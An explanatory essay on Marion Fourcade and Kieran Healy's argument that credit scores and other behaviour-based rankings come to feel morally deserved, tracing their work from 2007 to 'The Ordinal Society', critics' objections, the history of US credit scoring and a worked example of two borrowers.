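# Fourcade and Healy on why scores and rankings feel deserved

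## The claim and the view of markets behind it

The sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy study how firms and governments score people. They argue that scores built from records of what people have done come to look like measures of what people deserve. For example, a bank charges one borrower more than another because a formula predicts that the first is more likely to miss payments. This is a technical judgement about risk, but the formula uses the borrower's past conduct, so the higher price looks like the result of the borrower's own choices, and the inequality between the two borrowers looks earned.

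The whole claim holds only if several things are true, and some can be true without the others. A bank may present its scores as fair without convincing borrowers, and borrowers who are convinced may still fight a score that hurts them. A lender's advertising shows how the lender would like people to think about scores, but not what they actually think.

Fourcade, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Healy, of Duke University, make their fullest statement in *The Ordinal Society* (Harvard University Press, 2024), a book about digital capitalism. They describe a society "oriented toward, justified by, and governed through measurement". Over some fifty years, they argue, computers and then phones made it easy to record much of what people do, and organisations began to use those records to decide whom to serve and on what terms. People the system classifies well tend to find the results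 convenient and to feel that the convenience is somehow morally right. Those it classifies badly get harsher treatment, which also carries a moral judgement. *Every Relevant Detail* (2025), a review essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, points out that most critics of digital technology worry about control, while Fourcade and Healy worry mainly about hierarchy. The reviewer also complains that the book never quite settles what is wrong with that hierarchy, since some rankings are harmless and some inequalities were unjust long before anyone computed them.

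### Scores, ranks and desert

In this argument, a score is a number that an organisation computes from records about a person and uses to decide what to offer or charge them. The American credit score is the standard example. Lenders report how much each customer owes and whether the customer pays on time. A scoring company turns these reports into a number, which another lender who has never met the customer uses to accept or refuse an application and set the interest rate. On Sean Carroll's Mindscape podcast, Healy described the credit score as a number for which people are "sort of morally responsible", and one that any shop assistant can call up. He added that it now makes life easier or harder in areas it wasn't designed for.

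Ordinal classification ranks people as higher or lower, as finishing places in a race do, while nominal classification sorts them into kinds, such as blood groups. The book's title also contains a French joke, which Healy explained to Carroll. When IBM needed a French name for its new machines in the 1950s, it consulted Jacques Perret, a Latin professor at the Sorbonne. He proposed *ordinateur*, an old theological word for a God who brings order to the world, and it is still the French word for a computer.

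Categories and rankings depend on each other. Someone has to decide who counts as a borrower before borrowers can be ranked, and a ranking produces new categories once someone picks a cut-off. Lenders divide a continuous scale into "prime" and "subprime" customers, and schools call children above a certain IQ "gifted". In *Categories All the Way Down*, Fourcade and Healy (2017) argue that such measures repeatedly end up as "nominal classifications of essential worth". A low credit score describes a payment history, but calling someone a "bad credit risk" turns it into a description of a type of person, which easily leads to a judgement of character.

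How much of society works this way is disputed. In Chorev and colleagues' *Symposium on The Ordinal Society* (2025), the sociologist Greta Krippner finds the book somewhat "totalizing" and offers insurance as a counterexample. She argues that insurers still set prices largely by group, using gender, marital status and age, despite the publicity about dashboard trackers and fitness bands. Fourcade and Healy reply that they never thought ranks had replaced kinds, that the law allows insurers to keep their old categories, and that the industry is catching up fast. Krippner's example also matters for the moral side of the argument, because a young driver doesn't choose his age and so can hardly take a high premium as a verdict on his conduct. The argument should work best where a score draws on behaviour, or on something that looks like behaviour.

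Desert is what a person merits through their actions, not what they get through luck or circumstance. A nurse who works an extra shift deserves the extra pay, while a lottery winner is entitled to the prize without having done anything to deserve it. Most real outcomes depend partly on actions and partly on luck or circumstance, and a credit file does not separate them. A missed payment can leave the same mark whether the customer forgot it or could not make it after losing a job.

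### Three views of the market, and a fourth

Fourcade and Healy considered whether markets pass moral judgement on people before they took an interest in scores. *Moral Views of Market Society* (Fourcade and Healy 2007) reviewed what social scientists had written about markets and morals. It started from the economist Albert Hirschman, who had asked in 1982 how intellectuals through history had judged market society. Hirschman found three views: that markets civilize people, that they destroy the moral basis of society, and that they are too weak to do much of either.

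The civilizing view, known as *doux commerce* (gentle commerce), was the common one for most of the eighteenth century. Montesquieu thought that trade made manners gentler. Adam Smith observed that the Dutch, the most commercial people in Europe, were also the most faithful to their word. Fourcade and Healy call the modern version the "liberal dream". Its defenders include Deirdre McCloskey, who argues that markets teach virtues such as honesty and responsibility, and Milton Friedman, who argued that economic freedom is a condition of political freedom. There is some support for their view from experiments in fifteen small-scale societies, where people with more exposure to markets made more generous offers when dividing a sum of money with a partner.

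The view Hirschman called destructive came with Marx and other nineteenth-century critics, who held that capitalism erodes its own moral foundations. In its modern version, the "commodified nightmare", the philosopher Michael Sandel distinguishes two complaints: that poor people's consent to a bargain is often not free, and that buying and selling degrades certain goods, such as human organs, even when everyone consents. Karl Polanyi's history of the English Poor Law of 1834 also belongs to this view. It bears directly on who deserves what, because the reformers who cut relief to the poor argued largely in moral terms, claiming that relief removed the poor's self-restraint. Margaret Somers and Fred Block found much the same argument in the American welfare reform of the 1990s. People blamed the poor for their poverty long before credit scores existed, so a theory of scoring has to show what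 scores add.

On the third view, older customs and institutions hold markets back or shape them. Fourcade and Healy call the modern form "feeble markets" and place most economic sociology in it. Frank Dobbin's study of nineteenth-century railways is typical. American officials wanted above all to protect local self-government and prevent corruption. French officials feared logistical chaos and put the state in charge, while British officials wanted to protect individual sovereignty. Each country organised its railways differently, and all three systems worked.

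Hirschman's scheme treats the market and morality as separate things, one of which affects the other. Fourcade and Healy add a fourth view, "moralized markets", in which the two are not separate and markets are "explicitly moral projects". To run a market, people have to decide what may be sold, who can be trusted and what counts as a fair price, and in doing so they also define who and what is worthy.

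Viviana Zelizer's 1979 history of life insurance is one of their main examples. A life insurance policy pays out when somebody dies, and many people saw this as sacrilege, a way of making money from death. The market could spread only after people came to see a policy as a morally responsible investment. That change took deliberate effort, which included surrounding the purchase of a policy with ritual as the trade in policies grew.

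Zelizer's later study of child labour describes how morality shrank a market, whereas it had helped to build the one for insurance. In the late nineteenth century children worked for wages. Reformers then took them out of the labour market, and adults came to value children for sentimental reasons and see them as priceless.

Fourcade and Healy follow the French sociologist Émile Durkheim in using "moral" for whatever a society or group "defines as good or bad, legitimate or inappropriate", with no appeal to a universal standard. When they call a market moral, they mean that its participants use it to sort the good from the bad, not that the market itself is good. A reader can accept that description of credit scoring and still think the sorting cruel.

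This definition implies that the sorting can change. Fourcade and Healy say that moral valuations vary and that people contest them, often in court. Blood donation in the United States moved from gift to partial market and back between the 1960s and the 1980s, and both sides of the dispute over paying for organs claim to be morally right. If people can dispute valuations in this way, those whom a market ranks low can reject their ranking. But Fourcade and Healy argue that some parties have far more power than others, and that defending a practice as efficient makes it seem apolitical and therefore more legitimate. Even the protesters often end up asking for better standards and more measurement.

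Fourcade and Healy already discuss credit reporting in the essay, in a passage on the agencies that monitor individuals, companies and whole countries. They describe the agencies' reports and ratings as "profoundly disciplining" as well as informative, because people who know that someone is watching learn to watch themselves. This passage is about as close as the 2007 essay comes to the later theory. The essay reviews other scholars' work and has no data of its own on what borrowers believe.

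### From the essay to the book

Max Weber held that people belong to the same class when they face the same chances in the market. In *Classification situations* (2013), Fourcade and Healy argued that firms now create class positions by sorting customers. How a lender classifies a borrower, for example, shapes what credit she can get and what she pays for it. In *Seeing like a market* (2017), they extended the argument from credit to digital records of every sort. They called the advantage a person draws from good records and scores "eigencapital" (or "übercapital"), and predicted that people would experience their positions as morally deserved. Their 2024 book expanded the argument into an account of a whole society. Its conclusion is titled "The Unbearable Rightness of Being Ranked".

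Near its end, *Seeing like a market* draws on *Moral Views of Market Society*, citing the 2007 essay for the statement that "classification situations become moral projects". The meaning of "moral project" changed in the ten years between them. In 2007 it was a market, which people argued about openly, whereas in 2017 it is a single customer's position, which a formula assigns from that customer's own file. Zelizer's histories show people changing their minds about what may have a price, but they do not show people accepting a market's ranking of themselves, which the new claim requires. Fourcade and Healy seem aware of this gap. After setting out the argument, they add "Or so we claim", and they describe the present as fragments of a possible future.

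Fourcade (2017), in *The fly and the cookie*, partly closes the gap. The paper was her presidential address to the Society for the Advancement of Socio-Economics, at Berkeley in 2016. In it she repeats the 2007 definition of morality and asks what moral feelings do in a digital economy. She takes her list of feelings from Adam Smith. The sense of propriety is the feeling that some conduct is simply what one does. The sense of merit is the feeling that someone deserves reward or punishment, which Smith called "good or ill desert".

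Fourcade's main illustration is the picture of a fly that Amsterdam's Schiphol airport put in its urinals. Men aimed at the flies, and spillage fell by 80 per cent. The picture changes behaviour but records nothing. She then turns to urinals with game consoles. The Japanese company Sega made some that measured the user's performance and kept score. Fourcade imagines that this score turned out to predict reliability or some other trait that employers and lenders value. High scorers would boast about it, other companies would buy the data and use it to set their prices, and a device for keeping floors clean would have become a measure of the person. In the last version, the fly plants a tracker, the "cookie" of her title, which follows the man out of the washroom and reports on everything he does next.

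Fourcade admits that this is far-fetched and says she means it mostly as a metaphor. Her tamer, real example is Stackup, a browser extension that measured how much time people spent reading online and invited them to show the results to employers or college admissions offices as evidence of their "passion" and "engagement". According to Fourcade, its founders thought of it as a variant of the credit score. She argues that if it caught on, it would create a new standard of worth, designed by a company to make money. She calls the result an "economic morality".

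Stackup is an example of a company offering people a new way to feel deserving, though the address has no figures on how many took up the offer. In Silicon Valley, Fourcade interviewed engineers and marketers who were ambivalent about big data. They praised it in public but admitted in private that they dreaded its effect on the next generation, and they kept a close watch on their own children's lives online.

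Smith's list also includes the sense of justice, which has the opposite effect. As Fourcade reads him, it measures the gap between what people think they merit and what they get. She takes the phrase "moral economy" from the historian E. P. Thompson, who used it to explain why English crowds rioted over food in the eighteenth century. Local people were used to buying grain first and at better prices, until middlemen began to tempt farmers with offers from distant markets. In Thompson's account, the rioters knew the market price and thought it illegitimate. Fourcade expects the sense of injustice to be especially strong in a society that declares everyone equally worthy but treats people differently in practice. A country that scores its citizens while calling them equals would seem to fit that description.

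## How a record of behaviour becomes a judgement of merit

A borrower who pays more than her neighbour may blame the bank, in which case she feels wronged, or she may blame herself. In *Seeing like a market*, Fourcade and Healy argue that scoring pushes people towards blaming themselves. Most of the argument takes up two pages at the end of the article, and it goes by fast. Laid out in order, it has seven steps:

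1. Organisations record what people do, such as paying a bill late, and seldom record why.
2. Anyone who reads the record treats its contents as a series of choices.
3. Luck and circumstance drop out, because the record has no place for them.
4. A formula turns the record into a score by the same rule for everyone, so the result looks impartial.
5. The reason for good or bad treatment then seems to lie in the person who receives it.
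6. People begin to manage themselves by the score.
7. People who score well feel that they have earned the ease that comes with it.

Only the loss of information about luck and circumstance follows from logic alone. A score, s, is calculated from everything in a person's file, x, by some formula f, so s = f(x). The file depends on the person's choices, c, and on luck, l, so x = g(c, l). Two people with the same file get the same score, however different their reasons. If two people make the same choices but one is unlucky, their files can differ, and so can their scores. A better formula can't fix this, because it would still have no information about l beyond what x contains.

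A lender that could see wages arriving in a borrower's account would notice when they stopped. If she had just lost her job, this extra information would probably count against her, because the lender wants to predict whether she will miss payments, and losing her job makes that more likely. If the lender were judging what she deserved, her bad luck would be an excuse.

The factual claim that records contain only behaviour is only roughly true. Fourcade and Healy write that scores "seem to record only behavior", and *Categories All the Way Down* gives a counterexample. A credit score commonly depends on the share of the credit limit a customer is using. To take made-up figures, a customer who owes $1,000 on a card with a $4,000 limit is using 25 per cent of it. If the bank cuts the limit to $2,000, she is using 50 per cent, and her score falls although she has done nothing.

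The remaining steps are guesses about psychology and culture. Fourcade and Healy explain why people read behaviour as choice by pointing to a change in the social sciences. Scholars who assumed that people were rational used to attribute bad decisions to poor information or a limited ability to process it. Once firms could record what people did, people's reasoning mattered less. That left a list of actions, which economists and ordinary people tend to describe as choices. This is plausible as intellectual history, but it doesn't establish how a borrower or a loan officer reads a late payment.

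The claim that a formula looks impartial is easier to accept, because a formula is impartial in the sense that it applies the same rule to everyone. In a passage that *Every Relevant Detail* quotes from their book, Fourcade and Healy go further and write that "the apparent power of its methods justifies the ostensible rightness of its hierarchies". But a method can work well and still treat people in ways they don't deserve. An insurer may correctly predict that people with a certain inherited disease will die young, but few people would say they deserve a higher premium for it.

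On self-management, Fourcade and Healy argue that measurements turn into instructions: "Spend, but in a controlled way. Drive, but not too fast." They mention credit seminars, financial self-help and lending circles, which are groups that help their members raise their FICO score, the best-known American credit score. These examples show that people take scores seriously, but not that they see them as moral judgements. Fourcade and Healy describe the lending circles as a way to trick the scoring formula, and someone can try to trick a formula without thinking that it measures her worth.

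Fourcade and Healy base the idea that high scorers feel they have earned their ease on a comparison with the gentleman traveller, who relied on his word and a letter of introduction when abroad. A good digital record now gives its owner the same trusted standing among strangers. When the system works, no shop assistant questions her honesty, and she never sees the checks that stop other people. One of the two authors noticed these checks only when they failed and her card company refused a payment at a petrol station in a poor neighbourhood of Oakland, California. The clerk, with "resigned anger", blamed the station's location, and a few minutes later the same card worked in Berkeley. The story supports the claim about ease, since the customer normally notices nothing. But the clerk, whom the system put at a disadvantage, didn't think that he or his customers had earned this distrust.

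### Two borrowers and a lost pay cheque

In Fourcade and Healy's best example, a payment missed through bad luck ends up in the record as a poor personal choice, and a bill paid by a parent ends up as a wise one. An imaginary case with made-up figures shows how this works.

Ruth and Daniel work for the same firm, earn the same wage and are equally careful with money. One month the firm fails to pay them when each has a credit card payment due. Ruth's mother pays hers, but Daniel's parents have nothing to spare, and he pays six weeks late. Two years later both apply for a five-year, $20,000 car loan.

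| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Lost one pay cheque | Lost one pay cheque |
| Who covered the bill | Her mother | Nobody |
| What the file contains | Paid on time | Paid late |
| Interest rate on the car loan | 7% | 12% |
| Monthly payment | $396 | $445 |
| Total interest over five years | $3,760 | $6,690 |

The payments come from the standard loan formula, M = Pr / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where P is the sum borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and n the number of months. Daniel pays about $49 a month more than Ruth, or roughly $2,930 more in all.

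The card company recorded only that one customer paid on time and the other didn't. Its entries leave out the part luck played. Both people were careful and had the same misfortune, but one had a mother with spare cash. The car lender has only those entries to work with. Nobody in the story is prejudiced or makes a mistake. The lender may even be right that Daniel is the greater risk, since someone without family money is more likely to miss a payment the next time his wages stop. In that case the prediction is accurate because of his parents' poverty, for which he is not responsible.

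A stranger comparing the two files would probably conclude that Ruth was more responsible. But Daniel knows why he paid late. To believe he deserves the higher price, he would have to forget his reasons and see himself as the lender does. Fourcade and Healy think this happens, and write that markets "are teaching us to see ourselves in that way, too". But they don't explain how people come to see themselves this way despite what they remember. Their theory fits Ruth's case more easily. She has little reason to think about her mother's cheque when the lender offers her 7 per cent, and the offer is flattering. So the argument gives more reason to expect people with high scores to be complacent than to expect people with low scores to agree with their scores.

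### Eigencapital and the profitable bad customer

A good record would matter still more if its owner could carry the benefit from one market to the next. This is the idea behind what Fourcade and Healy call eigencapital, after the eigenvectors that analysts use to reduce a large table of measurements to a few underlying dimensions. The concept extends the work of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that familiarity with the tastes of the dominant class is a form of capital because it helps a person fit in and succeed. Bourdieu insisted that this "cultural capital" was hard to measure, whereas eigencapital consists of measurements. Those who have it get better prices, better service and "kinder consideration". In 2017 Fourcade and Healy said it existed mainly "in potentia". According to *Every Relevant Detail*, the book also concedes that nobody has yet brought all the data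 about a person together or reduced it to one number.

A person can have high market value without high standing. Companies pay high prices for lists of people with gambling problems or with chronic illnesses that require medication, although neither condition would raise anyone's standing. In the car loan example, if Daniel makes every payment, the lender earns $6,690 in interest from him and $3,760 from Ruth, so it earns more from the customer it rated worse. Whether it earns more from customers like Daniel as a group depends on how many of them default.

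The same gap appears when companies reward behaviour that suits them. Fourcade (2021), in *Ordinal citizenship*, observes that card companies favour people with long histories and heavy, varied use of credit, while a prudent person who rarely borrows hardly registers. The odd-job platform TaskRabbit favours workers who complete more tasks over those who merely do their tasks well. She quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek, who said openly that markets don't pay people according to merit and that we expect others to pay us what our services are worth to them. Fourcade accepts the distinction, but argues that if scores were really about merit, the rules would be clear enough for people to follow, whereas they are obscure and change often. She calls merit "an efficient psychological vehicle" that lends the system legitimacy.

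On this view, people who treat a score as a measure of merit misunderstand what it is for, and the theory depends on their continuing to do so even while companies profit from their bad scores. In *Categories All the Way Down*, Fourcade and Healy describe how this might feel. Lenders encourage subprime customers to think that an expensive loan is "right for them", and they often do. But a customer can feel that a loan suits her needs without feeling that she deserves its price, and Hayek's defence of markets doesn't depend on her feeling that she deserves it.

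Another objection to eigencapital concerns incentives. Chorev (2025), in *The digitalizing process*, reads the book as predicting a single ranking that sums up everything about a person, and asks who would want to build one. A card company and a university admissions office need to know different things, so each should prefer its own measure. Apart from China's social credit system, she sees little evidence of a move towards one ranking, and China's government is unusually centralised. She adds that Bourdieu was interested in how people convert one kind of capital into another, as when a family with new money pays for a prestigious school. Adding all the kinds together hides those conversions.

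In their reply to Chorev, Fourcade and Healy say that they never predicted a world that ranks everybody on one explicit scale. They point out that American credit alone has many competing scores, and that China has several social credit systems. A credit score is only one part of eigencapital and a poor summary of the whole, just as a single diploma is of cultural capital. They accept her point about conversion and add that measurement should make it easier, since online influence, for example, is simpler to turn into money once it has been measured.

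The 2017 article supports Fourcade and Healy, because it already said that eigencapital "does not boil down to a single measure". But it also said that dragnets, scores and interventions would have to "fuse" into a more encompassing system before eigencapital came close to what they had in mind, so Chorev's reading is understandable. Her objection weakens the claim about desert less than it weakens the picture of a whole society ranked in order. If Daniel had a bad credit score and an excellent driving score, he could hardly treat them as one verdict on his character. But a single score can still shape moral judgements if it is used widely enough outside its original setting. When a landlord or an employer reads a credit report as a sign of trustworthiness, a late card payment affects how people judge Daniel in settings unrelated to lending.

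### From loans to public benefits

*Ordinal citizenship* extends the argument from markets to the state. Fourcade begins with the British sociologist T. H. Marshall, who wrote in 1950 that access to "the life of a civilized being" should not depend on wealth alone. In the twentieth century governments turned education, healthcare, housing and social insurance into rights, at least in principle. Marshall saw that these rights would also create new inequalities. Once every child can go to school, schools sort children by how well they do, and the winners have a diploma to justify their position. Michael Young, who coined the word "meritocracy" in a 1958 satire, predicted that the winners would convince everyone else to blame only themselves.

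Fourcade argues that something similar is happening with credit and digital services. Both have become part of full membership of society, and in the United States a bad credit check can keep a person from getting a flat, a job or an insurance policy. Companies now serve people they once excluded, but on terms that depend on how each person behaves. Schools teach the required behaviour, and by February 2020, 45 American states included personal finance in their curriculum standards. Marshall thought financial emergencies called for public support, whereas children now learn that managing debt well will protect them.

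Governments have begun to treat people in the same way. In Australia, welfare recipients who miss a required activity get "demerit points" and risk losing their payments. Unemployed people there must also keep their own records online, including a list of the jobs they have applied for, whether or not those jobs are suitable or even available. These records also leave out the circumstances behind people's conduct. In February 2020 the US Department of Homeland Security began to apply a rule that brought credit scores and reports into decisions about immigrants seeking permanent residence. The department reasoned that a low score signals a risk of relying on public support later. If Daniel were an immigrant seeking permanent residence, his late card payment could have counted against him.

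The moral language is plainer in these cases than in lending. A bank can defend Daniel's 12 per cent as the price of risk without saying what he deserves, but a "demerit" is by definition a mark of blame. A private lender can simply decline to do business with someone, while a government that withdraws support from a citizen has to give a reason, and misconduct is an old and convenient one. Benefits are therefore the best place to look for officials who present scores as deserved, though claimants may or may not agree with them.

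Fourcade makes a stronger claim, that ranking is "inherently moralizing" because any queue or order of priority is also a moral order. That seems too strong. Customers in a bakery may be indignant if someone jumps the queue, but nobody thinks the person at the front has a better character. People judge someone by a ranking only if they believe it reflects something about that person. Fourcade argues that scores encourage this belief, and cites an experiment by Fabien Accominotti and a colleague in which fixed, official-looking measures strengthened people's belief that social positions were deserved.

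### What is left for the feeling of desert to do

In 2017 Fourcade and Healy wrote that the new measures "are also presented, and experienced, as a moralized system of opportunities and just deserts". In the article's last pages, they add that individual scoring is "harder to contest politically". These claims about presentation, experience and politics need different kinds of evidence. Official rules and advertisements show only how institutions present scores, so researchers have to ask people how they experience them. To show that this experience protects scoring, researchers would have to find that people who think a score is fair challenge it less than people who don't, or that scoring survives attacks because enough of the public thinks it is fair.

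Fourcade and Healy themselves argue that scores are hard to contest because people are treated individually. This explanation doesn't depend on anyone feeling that the scores are deserved. When a bank refuses every applicant from one district, those applicants share an obvious grievance and can organise. Daniel doesn't know who the other borrowers paying 12 per cent are, and their files differ from his. These borrowers could all think the price outrageous and still have trouble acting together.

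Fourcade and Healy hedge their argument with the phrase "Or so we claim", followed by a list of mostly technical obstacles: scoring systems are blunt, big data may produce small insights, and in practice people get absurd recommendations and terrible dates. The phrase expresses more doubt about whether scoring systems will work than about how people will feel if they do. Fourcade (2021) addresses feelings more directly in *The unbearable rightness of being ranked*, a reply to commentators on her lecture, where she writes that how people actually experience being ranked "is an empirical question". Discussing university rankings and Chinese social credit, she describes the experience as swinging between "surveillant panic and blissful irrelevance", neither of which is a feeling of having got what one deserves.

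In *Tales of light and darkness*, Fourcade and Healy (2025) later replied to four reviewers, some of whom wanted more about remedies and resistance. They give two reasons why resistance is difficult. People often find these systems irresistible to use, and the systems shape behaviour directly, "bypassing subjectivity (and thus the need for persuasion)". They illustrate the first reason with Uber in Buenos Aires, which the anthropologist Juan Manuel del Nido studied. It is hard to outlaw a service that people badly want. Yet in the same reply they also say that algorithms produce "moral intuitions about deservingness" that hide structural inequalities. If a system can steer people without persuading them, it isn't obvious why their intuitions about desert should matter.

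One way to reconcile the two statements is to separate persuading people from changing what they believe. Ruth may come to believe she earned her 7 per cent without anyone persuading her, simply because the offer arrives and the process is smooth. This removes the contradiction over persuasion but not the one over subjectivity, since a belief about what one deserves is subjective. It also doesn't explain what effect the belief has.

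Believing that a rate is deserved has very little effect on the transaction itself. Daniel signs for a car loan at 12 per cent because he needs a car to get to work, and he would sign whether or not he thought the rate was fair. Fourcade and Healy mention the nervousness people feel during a credit check at a car dealer as a sign that scores have become measures of character. But that nervousness would be just as natural in someone who only feared being turned down.

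The belief could matter more when people argue about the rules. Suppose a legislator proposed that lenders should ignore a late payment that followed a lost pay cheque. Daniel would gain from the change, though shame about his record might keep him from speaking up for it. Ruth might oppose it because she believes that careful people like her would end up paying for careless ones, and officials with good scores might agree with her. In that case, the belief that scores are deserved would protect scoring mainly because people with good scores held it. The theory could then hold even if people with low scores felt a great deal of resentment. It would be harder to defend if people with high scores, and the officials who write the rules, also thought that scores were undeserved.

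## What the history of credit scoring shows

American officials began to endorse credit scoring in the 1970s because they thought it would reduce discrimination. According to Fourcade and Healy in *Classification situations*, these officials saw scoring as a neutral, objective way to decide who could be trusted with a loan. But an official can believe that a formula treats black and white applicants alike without believing that people with low scores deserve them.

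### From the loan officer to the formula

Moral judgement was part of lending long before anyone computed a score. Credit officers at banks and shops met applicants in person. They considered an applicant's appearance, manner and conversation, listened to local gossip, and relied on their experience of "social types" and the morals they expected of each. Credit reporting companies appeared in the nineteenth century and put borrowers into ranked grades. By the 1950s the industry was using statistics to predict repayment, but its files still contained news of marriages, promotions and arrests. If anything, scoring removed a good deal of the open talk about character from lending.

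Anti-discrimination law encouraged lenders to replace loan officers' judgment with scoring formulas. In 1974 Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 it added race, religion and national origin. Relying on a loan officer's hunch now carried a legal risk, which lenders could reduce by using a formula that left out the forbidden facts.

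William Fair, one of the inventors of credit scoring, disagreed with Congress about what made a score fair. The Emancipator reports that in testimony to Congress in 1979, he argued that using information agnostically was inherently fair and objected to the ban on using race and gender. He thought a fair score used whatever predicted default, while Congress thought some facts should be excluded even if they predicted it. The idea that a credit score looks only at conduct therefore owes at least as much to lawmakers as to statisticians. Neither side needed to claim that a borrower with a low score was a worse person.

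### Everyone in, at different prices

Scoring also changed what lenders did with risky applicants. Suppose a lender must get back an average of $105 for every $100 it lends for a year, and loses everything when a borrower defaults. If p is the chance of default and r the interest rate, it needs (1 − p)(1 + r) = 1.05. A borrower with a 1 per cent chance of default must pay about 6 per cent interest, and one with a 10 per cent chance about 17 per cent. If the law caps interest at 12 per cent, the lender turns the riskier borrower away. Without the cap, it can lend to both if it can tell them apart, which a score helps it do.

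American limits on interest rates weakened after 1978, when the Supreme Court ruled in the Marquette case that a state could not enforce its limit against a national bank based in another state. Banks moved to the most lenient states, and other states relaxed their rules to compete. Fourcade and Healy argue that over the following decades, lenders largely shifted from deciding who could borrow to deciding how much each borrower would pay.

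Fourcade and Healy cite the spread of bank accounts as evidence that more people came into the system. Between 1989 and 2007, the share of American households with an account for everyday payments rose from 85 to 92 per cent. Among the poorest fifth, it rose from 56 to 75 per cent. But Fourcade and Healy add that the share of people who had trouble getting ordinary credit grew in almost every group except the most privileged. Many turned to payday lenders, which advance small sums against the next pay cheque, typically at annual rates above 400 per cent. The number of payday shops grew from 2,000 in 1996 to 23,600 in 2007. Customers need a bank account to use these shops, so the spread of accounts helped create the market.

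Payday lending is good evidence that people gain access to credit on expensive terms, but it is weaker evidence about scoring, because one borrower whom Fourcade and Healy quote says that these lenders don't check credit. A passage they quote from *The Banker*, a British trade magazine, fits their argument better. The magazine advised banks to stop lending cheaply to reliable accountants, lawyers and civil servants, and to use credit scoring to find profitable customers among the people they used to reject.

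Chorev complains that *The Ordinal Society* concentrates on discrimination that persists and neglects what Fourcade and Healy showed in 2013, that scoring brought people into the credit market and then treated them unequally through prices. They don't address this complaint directly in their reply, though they do say that these systems "include as a prelude to stacking". The book's omission matters for their claim about why scores feel deserved. A woman whom every bank refuses can easily see herself as excluded. If a bank offers her a loan at 17 per cent and tells her how to qualify for 6, it is harder for her to say that the system has excluded her, and others can more easily say that getting the lower rate is up to her.

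### What the poor should pay

Fourcade and Healy describe a change in moral views about who should get easier credit terms. Much early popular credit in the United States came from mutual associations, small groups whose members saved together so that each could buy a home. Reformers also argued that poor people needed protection from exploitative lenders. From the 1970s, as lenders reached customers they had previously excluded, the idea that the poor should get better terms because they were poor gradually gave way to the view that terms should depend "solely on one's prior credit-related behavior". Fourcade and Healy say people now take this view almost completely for granted.

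Fourcade and Healy's history comes closest here to showing a change in ideas about what people deserve, but the evidence is indirect because it concerns institutions. They report that credit unions merged and mutual savings banks became companies with shareholders, but also that the number of customers of mutual organisations did not fall substantially. The older ideal wasn't always generous either. Between the world wars, experts at the Russell Sage Foundation persuaded most states to raise the legal interest rate on small loans, so that respectable lenders would enter the business and drive out illegal ones. This protected poor borrowers from loan sharks by letting lenders charge them more than the old limit. The rules of lending did change, but the article has no before-and-after surveys to show how far the public's morals changed with them.

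A 2009 survey suggests that many poor Americans had little contact with credit scoring. Only 18 per cent of those with incomes below $25,000 had obtained their credit report, compared with 56 per cent of those with incomes above $75,000. Economists tend to attribute such gaps to poor financial literacy, but Fourcade and Healy see them as a sign that poorer people are on the margins of mainstream credit. They write that scores are a "blind spot, or a lost cause" for people at the bottom of the scale, that people at the very top take them for granted, and that the middle classes watch them most anxiously. If so, the people who pay the most for credit are among the least likely to see their score as a judgement of themselves.

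Authorities in France and Germany regarded consumer loans as a danger to the borrower. They kept caps on interest rates, and kept personal debt much lower than in the United States. Fourcade and Healy counted about 0.17 personal credit cards per adult in France, 1.4 in the United Kingdom and 5.2 in the United States. They add that American-style scores were much less common in countries with larger welfare states, whose public registries mostly recorded serious defaults. Americans often borrow to pay for things that a welfare state would cover, such as medical bills or a period without wages, so a bad record in the United States is more likely to reflect illness or unemployment.

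This contrast strengthens an objection from the sociologist Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra, who took part in the same symposium as Chorev and asks whether the ordinal society exists outside the United States and Europe. He writes that credit scores matter in Mexico, Brazil, Chile and Argentina, but that none of these countries has a direct equivalent of Credit Karma, which customers use to track and manage their own credit. People there may pay a price set by a score without working to manage it themselves. Fourcade and Healy agree that countries differ and that only research can settle how much. They reply that smartphones have spread almost everywhere and that ranking can also arrive through politics and public benefits. They may be right about the technology, but the moral attitude doesn't necessarily come with it.

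American lenders still judged people by their records in 2025, using more data than before. According to Brubaker, Fourcade and colleagues in *Comment and Reply* (2025), credit bureaus commonly look directly into people's bank accounts for payments other than loan repayments. The industry presents this as a way to include people with low scores or none. The standard FICO score runs from 300 to 850, and each lender chooses its own cut-offs. Fannie Mae, which sets standards for many American mortgages, had six minimum scores, from 620 to 720, for loans assessed by hand, depending on factors such as the type of loan and the borrower's other debts. The same score could therefore be high enough for one mortgage and too low for another, which makes it hard to read as a fixed measure of character.

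### Blind scores and group gaps

Lenders stopped using race in their formulas, but racial gaps in scores remained. *Past Imperfect*, a report by the National Consumer Law Center, finds that Black and Latino communities have lower scores as a group than white and Asian ones. The center blames both centuries of legal discrimination and present-day bias.

Fourcade argued in *Ordinalization* (2016) that a racial gap in credit scores looks different when the formula ignores race. If a lender openly marks down black applicants, anyone can see that the lender produced the gap. But when the gap appears under a formula that ignores race, it seems to come from the applicants, and so looks like a difference in merit between whole populations.

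Repeating Ruth and Daniel's story across two groups shows why that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose each group has 100 equally careful people, and 20 in each lose a pay cheque. In the richer group, relatives cover the bills of 15 of them, so 5 people pay late. In the poorer group, relatives can help only 5, so 15 people pay late. A formula that doesn't use group membership will still give the poorer group lower scores on average, because that group has three times as many late payments.

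Not everyone reads the gap as one of merit, and the National Consumer Law Center saw it as an injustice. The same two readings appear in the argument over subprime mortgages, the expensive home loans that lenders sold to people with weak credit. In 1999 the Woodstock Institute reported that these made up 52.9 per cent of refinancing loans in mainly black neighbourhoods of Chicago, against 9.4 per cent in mainly white ones. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had welcomed the growth of such lending as a democratisation of credit. Campaigners replied that lenders were exploiting districts that banks had long refused to serve.

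Over the next few years, however, Congress and researchers argued more and more about whether black borrowers paid more than their incomes and credit histories justified. The title of a 2005 congressional hearing even referred to the credit that borrowers deserved. Both sides were now relying on actuarial fairness, the principle that it is fair to charge people according to their predicted cost. Campaigners could use this principle to accuse a lender of overcharging a borrower with a good record, but it did little for a borrower whose record was bad because banks had lent too little in her neighbourhood for decades. Some critics go further and say that this way of arguing helps a country disown its past, because it turns what is owed to the victims of exclusion into a debt that they owe. The belief that people should get the credit they deserve didn't stop the protest in this case, but it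 limited what the protesters could ask for.

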